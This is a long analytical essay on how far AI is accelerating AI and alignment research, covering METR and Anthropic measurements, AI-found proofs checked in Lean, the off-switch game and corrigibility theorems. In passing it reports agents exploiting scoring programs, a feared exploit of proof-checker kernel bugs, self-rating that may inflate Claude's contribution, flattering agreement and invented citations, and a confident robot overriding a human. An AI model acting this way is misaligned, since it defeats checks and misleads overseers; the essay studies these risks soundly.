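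Kwa doubts two assumptions behind that argument: that researchers spend their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for that reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need because it now takes less effort. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. But a 1.3-fold speed-up in other work would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, while noting that others at METR disagreed.

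Putting the third-quarter figure of 45 into the simple formula gives an uplift of 6.7, which would mean researchers became more than twice as productive in about three months. Unless the two figures count code differently, either research sped up enormously or much of the additional code was worth very little, and it's impossible to tell which from code volume alone.

Anthropic's description of the speed-up in April was closer to the predicted order. In its safety report on Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company estimated the speed-up at well below 2x and described it as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". But Anthropic did not publish its method, and the model is now several generations old.

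### Why people misjudge their own speed

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask researchers. In a poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

A randomised trial by METR in early 2025 is a reason to discount such answers. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2025). The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is not evidence about late 2026, but the developers misjudged their speed even though they were experts doing familiar work that they could time.

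METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. By then AI was so useful that many developers didn't want to take part if it meant working without it, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took. METR (2026) thinks AI likely speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

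People who correctly estimate how much time AI saves them can still overstate its benefit if AI changes what they work on. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so although the speed-up was large, the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's best work.

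Poor design can also make surveys less informative. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Surveys about conceptual work are probably even less reliable, since few researchers know how long they would have taken to find a good argument without AI help.

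### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure automation from records of the work itself, and published the resulting index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation from 0 to 5. The paper also includes measures of how well people oversee Anthropic's agents and how the company allocates computing power.

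*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, messages and documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance rated Claude's level of involvement. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

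The index rose sharply, but it doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of people's time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else had changed. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads. Claude provided both the evidence about each task and the rating, so if it tends to overestimate its own contribution, the result will be too high.

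A breakdown by stage would be more useful than the total for predicting whether experimental or conceptual alignment research will be automated first. A company could report about 26% if Claude led a quarter of the work at every stage, or if it led all of the implementation and none of the framing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published the most thorough outside measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

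METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

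*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a separate calculation by METR, which found that one of the leading indicators in a private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation.

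Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The redacted evidence might strengthen the case, as METR's confidence suggests, but METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

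### How much of the speed-up is faster thinking

For a company to progress twice as fast, its researchers' work must speed up by more than that, because progress also depends on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through better software and more training computation, so if training computation grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour has changed, labour must be 4 to 9 times what it was, the square of the software speedup. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about 10. Anthropic staff informally reported about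 12.

If implementation took half of researchers' time and they kept doing the same mix of work, making it instantaneous would only double their speed. For a ninefold uplift, the other half of the work would also have to go 4.5 times as fast. So if Cotra is roughly right, either AI has already sped up much of the planning, reading and interpreting, or researchers have found a way to replace those with large numbers of cheap experiments.

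*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to expect a much lower figure. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to increase their computing power for experiments proportionally. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

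In Cotra's version of the formula, if computing power rises along with labour, doubling progress takes only 2 to 3 times as much labour instead of 4 to 9 times. Faster coding alone could nearly account for a twofold increase in labour, so the doubling could mean that AI mainly speeds up coding or that it does much more. Telling which is right requires knowing how much extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers for experiments. Tadepalli infers that there was an increase from the company's incentives, but the supply of chips may not have kept pace with labour.

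AI assistance may also have contributed less to the acceleration than either of them assumes. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. That speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models seemed to explain the acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well.

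METR's 80% figure is about what keeps the pace high now, so a different cause in 2025 wouldn't refute it. But METR's reasons are redacted, and the public scores alone could result from a new training method, a larger model or faster researchers.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually high score for one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, *The News International* reported.

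The two companies may use AI differently, and their indices are not the same. But if Google DeepMind's October report was accurate, AI can write most of a laboratory's code while other stages still limit how fast research goes.

### What alignment teams would need to measure

The headline figures from Anthropic, METR and Google DeepMind describe AI development as a whole, so they don't show whether alignment teams gain more or less than others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) identify this gap in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and propose measures that could show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the existing evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to disclose. It isn't clear whether any company records how much AI speeds up each stage of its alignment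 researchers' work.

Anthropic's split of computing power between AI development and safety can't replace the missing measurements of research speedup. According to IT之家, the company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power, so the split is a poor guide to effort. It is an even poorer guide to conceptual work, which could double in speed without using more chips.

A useful measurement would start with how much time researchers spend framing the problem, finding an approach, implementing it, analysing the results and writing them up, for both experimental and conceptual projects. It would count time spent supervising agents and reading their output, since otherwise work that had only moved from one stage to another would look like time saved. It would also have to fix the list of projects in advance, so that extra low-effort tasks didn't inflate the result.

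Researchers' estimates of their own speed wouldn't be enough, so the team would need some form of random assignment. Few people would now agree to work without AI, but they might agree to use an older model, or to use AI for only some stages. Limiting AI to some stages would show where the speedup came from. If a random half of the projects used AI only for implementation and the rest used it throughout, the difference in speed between the two groups would measure how much AI helps with thinking, reading and writing.

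Whole projects would probably be too few and too varied in length for a randomised trial. If project lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.2, a team would need about 60 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up at the usual 5% significance level. An alignment team would be unlikely to finish that many in a year. It could collect data faster by randomising smaller tasks, such as proposing the next experiment or finding the flaw in a draft, but it would then have to assume that speeding up these tasks speeds up whole projects.

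It would also have to measure quality. For an experimental project, blind reviewers could judge the proposal and then the finished paper, as in Si's two studies, and other teams could try to replicate the result. For a conceptual project, reviewers could read the argument when it was new and again a year later, after critics had time to look for errors. The second review would catch some arguments that looked good only at first. But by the time it was finished, the team would be using a different model.

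## What the automation of mathematics shows

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, usually within hours, so mathematicians don't have to wait a year for critics to find the errors. In 2026, AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Mathematics is as abstract as any research, so this is evidence that abstract work in general doesn't resist automation. In the same year, Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to write an acceptable paper on either of two open-ended machine-learning questions. Some alignment research already consists of theorems, and that research may be automated as quickly as mathematics.

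### How a computer checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps for a person to check, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, most often Lean.

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines a number *n* as even if there is some *r* with *n* = *r* + *r*. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, is even, one must find a number *t* and show that *a* + *b* = *t* + *t*. Choosing *t* = *r* + *s* works because the proof can cite Mathlib's rules for rearranging sums. With *t* = *r* instead, Lean would reject the proof and display the equation it couldn't establish. Mathlib now has nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

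A small program inside Lean called the kernel makes the final check of every proof, however long. If the kernel is sound, mistakes elsewhere in Lean can't let a false theorem through. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in kernels in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving what it had been asked to prove. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but programmers still responded to the worry by writing more independent checkers, including some with their own proof of correctness.

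### How models find and translate proofs

A model can build a formal proof one step at a time. After each step Lean displays what remains to be proved, so the model can try several continuations and abandon the unproductive ones. It can also write a complete draft, read Lean's error messages and revise. For a long proof, a team of agents can split the theorem into smaller ones and work on them separately. Lean checks each agent's piece, so nobody has to take it on trust.

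Models can also write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and then translate it into a formal language such as Lean, a step mathematicians call autoformalization. People used to do this by hand, and Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2025, an AI system translating a proof of the prime number theorem still needed human help whenever it got stuck. A year later, an Anthropic model produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof of the same theorem, conceded that the model had finished first in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog.

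The tools are no longer only for specialists. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can verify their own papers. An alignment theorist with a paper full of theorems could presumably do the same.

But models don't need Lean to write good proofs. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and more than half had no Lean code. Three of these have since been retracted because of a sign error. More errors may turn up, but so far this is some evidence that skill at proving things carries over to proofs no machine has checked. It is weaker evidence about arguments outside mathematics, where readers often disagree about whether a step follows.

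### Three results from 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 19 November, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he woke the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had an AI proof.

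Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in an easier mathematical setting and then steered the work towards one where they could combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial idea near the end. In an earlier attempt in August, a Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a partial result as a by-product. Anthropic reports that the model recommended that a human number theorist check this result.

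Alpöge released the November proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper explaining it. Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but computers could check it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 files compiled that afternoon and that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check was needed because a Lean file can introduce new axioms, including one that assumes the result being proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the following day.

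People contributed less to the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. A two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) has determinant *ad* − *bc* and permanent *ad* + *bc*. For an *n*-by-*n* matrix, the determinant can be computed with fewer additions and multiplications than some fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations for the permanent must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, though it is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

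Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, and quotes a Cambridge researcher's view that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

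The third result overturned something experts believed. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A clever method takes about *n*² steps, and most specialists thought no method could bring the exponent below 2. They thought the same about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a two-year-old draft that gives the reasons for these beliefs. Many people had tried and failed to do better, and 15 to 20 other problems would become faster to solve if either belief were false. The draft concedes that this is much thinner support than there is for P ≠ NP.

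*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Williams and Josh Alman (2026), lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This makes almost no practical difference, since the lower exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. But it refutes both hypotheses and several others that depended on them.

An internal Anthropic model found the proof. Williams and Alman removed parts that the model had reinvented unnecessarily, made a randomized algorithm deterministic, added missing citations and strengthened the result. Williams recognised the approach when she first saw the proof, because she had suggested it to her students years earlier. One of them had written up several failed attempts in 2023, and nobody had worked on the notes since.

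In a test, Williams gave those notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models, and each reached the essential result in roughly an hour with only two prompts. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts. The test was small and its conditions were favourable, because Williams ran the successful version only once per model and already knew which papers to supply. It does suggest that the human idea helped those models a great deal, and that the researchers had lacked only patient help carrying it out. But the stronger internal model had apparently found the same approach without the notes, so models may not need such hints for long.

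People posed all three problems and had long agreed that they were important. The results therefore show how well AI can answer mathematical questions, but give little evidence of how well it can choose them.

### Checking the statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

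Such mismatches are common. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed so.

This part of the check was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The definition of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.

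Other theorems need far more definitions. The AI company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Presumably a mistake in the definitions would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

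This is reassuring only because mathematicians already believed the classification. A successful proof is much weaker evidence that a new definition of a safe AI system is right, because the theorem is easier to prove if the definition requires too little.

### Alignment research that already consists of theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction would be a natural candidate for automation. A proof assistant could verify that their algorithm meets their criterion. However, the criterion concerns behavior in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so the theorems don't show how a real system would reason in limited time.

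Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Many of its theorems bound an agent's regret, which is how much less reward it collects than it would have by following the best policy from the start. Ordinary bounds often assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than its world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one in each set. AI could plausibly take over many of the programme's proofs, but somebody has to decide whether preparing for the worst case is the right standard.

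In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a pair of reward functions hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They proved that, if every policy is allowed, the pair is hackable unless both functions rank all policies identically or one treats all policies as equally good. The proof is sound, but it covers policies that training might never produce, so it doesn't show how often hacking will happen.

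Alignment theory has few machine-checked results, especially compared with the hundreds that OpenAI released in one day. The best recent example is in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which studies programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. These programs serve as a model of AI systems that might collude against their overseers. One program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can find a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate.

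Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough. This result is hard to guess, because each copy seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on forever, which suggests that both will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about a match between DupocBot and a related program, CupodBot, and checked their framework in Lean. They acknowledge using AI tools.

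In this case mathematics corrected a plausible informal argument, which is a good reason to want more mathematical work. But real AI systems rarely have each other's complete code or search for formal proofs about it. Duclaux and colleagues recognise the first problem and extend their framework to programs with only partial information about each other.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the result that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. It then defines in Lean what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences, and presents this as a rigorous foundation for alignment. The theorem is correct, but people often violate one of its axioms in experiments, and Lean can't establish whether the definition of alignment covers the problems people worry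 about.

### A worked example: the off-switch game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. In their game, the robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative. The robot aims to maximize *U* but doesn't know its value. It can act at once, which has an expected value of E[*U*], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

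Suppose the person knows *U* and always chooses correctly. They allow the action if *U* is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The theorem is that deferring is never worse than the alternatives:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

For any value of *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, and taking averages preserves both inequalities. Deferring beats acting by E[max(−*U*, 0)], the average harm that the person prevents, which is positive if there is any chance that *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

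Lean could verify all of this in a few lines, and nobody would need to check the algebra again. But it would verify only an inequality about averages, since the robot, the person and the switch are part of how the inequality is interpreted and do not appear in the inequality itself.

To see how much depends on that interpretation, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability *q* in either case. The expected value of acting is then 10(2*p* − 1), and the expected value of deferring is 10(*p* − *q*).

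| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The original theorem is still true but no longer applies. Deferring is better than acting only if *q* < 1 − *p*, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks the robot itself is. A robot that is 95% confident it is right will override a person who errs 10% of the time.

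The theorem also assumes that the robot wants what is good for the person, which is much of what alignment research is trying to achieve. The game gives the robot no way to mislead the person about *U*. A theorist can relax these assumptions and prove a new theorem, but has to judge each time which assumptions matter in reality.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents and shows that uncertainty can make them accept correction in particular cases. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses a version in which the participants don't observe everything, and proves that, in a single round, an agent of a certain design will neither resist shutdown nor seek it. For many rounds and imperfectly learned values, it proves only a limit on the probability of a violation.

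That limit depends on the mean-squared error of the learned values, so somebody has to show that the error is small for a real system. Even then, the system could make large errors in rare situations. A mean-squared error of 0.01 allows an error of 10 in one situation out of 10,000, and the situations in which an AI system would resist shutdown may be rare.

Philosophers can therefore accept these theorems and still disagree about how much danger they indicate, and a proof assistant could not settle that dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading informal and formal versions of the problem support the claim that shutting down AI could be catastrophically difficult. It argues that clarifying the problem may weaken some traditional arguments for existential risk.

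### Solving problems and understanding them

Many mathematicians think a field can solve its problems and still lose the understanding it values. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of problems solved will no longer be a good measure of progress.

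More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replied that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support formal proof, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they warn that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage.

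The medallists' objection applies differently to alignment, because understanding is the goal for mathematicians, while an alignment team mainly wants its system to be safe. The team could rely on a theorem whose proof nobody had read, as long as it understood the statement and knew that the assumptions held. In practice the assumptions will hold only roughly, so the proof matters. Anyone who follows the proof of the off-switch theorem can see where it uses the assumption that the person's judgement is perfect, and so what will go wrong when it isn't. That would be much harder to learn from 17 million lines of Lean.

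Early-career mathematicians have more immediate worries. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, and 69.9% of those who answered the question said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey was informal and spread through colleagues and group chats, so the figure may not represent the profession. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

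One respondent thought mathematicians used to both solve and explain, and that only the explaining would be left for people. Another was considering a move into AI safety. If many mathematicians make that move, alignment research will gain people trained to define things precisely as their skill at proving theorems becomes less scarce.

### Formal theory in a forecast

In forecasting, proving theorems is best treated like experimental work with an automatic score, and AI will probably master it sooner than most experiments. A proof needs no training runs, and a proof assistant is much harder to fool than the scoring programs that Wen and colleagues' agents exploited. The abstractness of this work has not prevented AI from automating it. AI may already be able to do most of the proving for alignment theorems. Few examples have been published, perhaps because few people have tried.

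Choosing definitions and deciding what a theorem implies about real systems belong with conceptual work, and they may take up much of an alignment theorist's time. If proofs take 60% of a theorist's time and AI makes them instantaneous, the theorist works at most 2.5 times as fast.

The true gain could be larger, because theorists test definitions partly by seeing what follows from them. Someone who can get a proof or a counterexample in an hour can discard a bad definition that day instead of after months of work. This would speed up some conceptual work too, but only where a bad definition leads to a theorem that somebody recognises as absurd. It would be stronger evidence that AI was catching up on conceptual work if alignment theorists adopted a model's definition because it let them prove things about real systems that they couldn't prove before.

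## The case that language models help thinking and reading first

A language model can help an alignment theorist long before it can produce a definition worth adopting. The theorist can ask it whether anyone has already tried a definition, what the standard objections are, or where a draft stops making sense. If this help is useful enough, AI will speed up conceptual work before experimental work, contrary to the argument from checkability.

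Language models may help conceptual research first, for mostly practical reasons. Conceptual work consists of text, which is what these models learn from, and a theorist can use them with a subscription rather than a computing cluster. The exchanges are short, so a person sees every reply and can discard the bad ones, while an agent running a two-day experiment has to get hundreds of steps right unsupervised. Theorists can also use output that is mostly wrong, because one good objection in ten may save a paper. A training script that is mostly wrong is useless, and even a working one may have to wait for chips.

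Suppose a theorist spends 40% of their time reading, 40% thinking and 20% writing. If a model makes reading three times as fast and writing twice as fast, but doesn't speed up thinking, the whole job goes about 1.6 times as fast. An experimenter who spends 40% of a project coding, 40% waiting for runs to finish and 20% thinking would get about the same overall speedup from an agent that makes coding ten times as fast. The shares are invented, but they show how a modest speedup in reading and writing could help a theorist as much as a much larger speedup in coding helps an experimenter.

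People who say a model helps them think may mean that they have more ideas, understand existing work faster, or reach sound new insights more often. The evidence for these claims differs greatly. Having more ideas helps little unless someone can pick out the good ones, as the blind comparisons of human and AI proposals showed. Faster understanding is a gain if the finished argument is as good as before. Only sound new insight would let AI take over the core of conceptual work.

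### Ought, Elicit and cyborgism

The idea of using language models to help people think is older than chatbots. Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, worried that machine learning would by default help most with tasks that have a clear measure of success, and wanted it to help as much with open-ended reasoning. Its early experiments used people in place of AI. In one series, each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes before handing it to the next, to test whether small, separate contributions could add up to good reasoning. Ought then built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, which became a separate company in 2023. Elicit's success has been narrower than Ought had hoped. It is best known for finding papers and extracting their findings into tables, where users can check each entry against the paper.

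Alignment researchers wanted such tools for themselves. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* describes a 2022 survey of how they worked, conducted to decide what to build. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous Janus proposed that researchers should steer language models by hand instead of turning them into autonomous assistants. They preferred base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Their main example of a tool was Loom, which displays text as a tree. The researcher generates several continuations of a passage, prunes the bad ones and carries on from any branch.

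Kees and Janus argued that the unreliability of language models could be an advantage. A researcher looking for ideas can use the best answers and ignore the rest, whereas a company selling a chatbot needs even the worst answers to be acceptable. They also thought alignment research was more verbal and philosophical than capabilities research, so tools for thinking in words might help it more. They admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal and that capabilities researchers could use the same tools.

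*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023) records that researchers pursued the idea that year in two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS. A tool called Pantheon followed in 2024, in which the user types out thoughts one at a time and AI characters respond with questions and comments meant to prompt the user's own thinking (*Pantheon Interface*). Pantheon's makers mostly expected to move on to other projects. The *Cyborgism* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, is a stub. Meanwhile, AI companies built the autonomous agents that Kees and Janus had warned against.

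### Search, and what theorists say about the rest

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, compared using models for programming with using them for his own research. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked. When he discussed alignment theory with models, he got "garbage". They agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. If he asked for papers on a niche topic, they usually invented plausible references.

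Language models can avoid inventing references by searching the literature before they answer. In the same year, Akari Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers and cites the passages it uses. Without a search, GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its citations. OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts, and when it used GPT-4o to write the answers, experts preferred them to answers written by other experts 70% of the time. But those questions had answers in the published literature, and many questions in alignment theory do not.

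A language model's search can mislead even when every paper it finds is genuine. Ben Stolovitz, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2025)), uses models as "secondary librarians" and says they reliably find primary sources that he has missed. But he distrusts them because they readily agree with any premise and supply citations for it. A theorist who asks a model to support a mistaken view will therefore probably get citations for it.

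The most useful recent account is a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, between two theorists who try to give a model some of their work at least once a day. One of them reports that models work best as "Google Search Plus Plus", recalling known facts that bear on a problem. Occasionally a model combines a few such facts into a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. The pair find models almost always useless for anything novel, because the output sounds relevant but makes no sense. But the same theorist says Claude Code now speeds up their coding dramatically.

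These two people use both kinds of help, and their direct comparison favours the rival forecast. But it reflects only their experience, and they were still testing the newest models, Fable and Sol. Another participant had noticed no real difference with those models but admitted becoming lazy about checking.

Demski also noticed that models help beginners more than experts, so the difference he felt might only show that he was a better safety researcher than programmer. A strong engineer with little background in philosophy might report the reverse. This effect would matter more for understanding existing work, where a newcomer has the most to gain, than for producing sound new insights, which have to be new to the whole field.

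### Tests of conceptual reasoning

Formal tests are more encouraging than these accounts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into one score. In the largest, which carries 60% of the weight, models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts. The score on this part is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and those of human experts, according to Epoch AI. Another 20% depends on consistency, such as not giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about agents that face accurate predictions of their behaviour or deal with near-copies of themselves.

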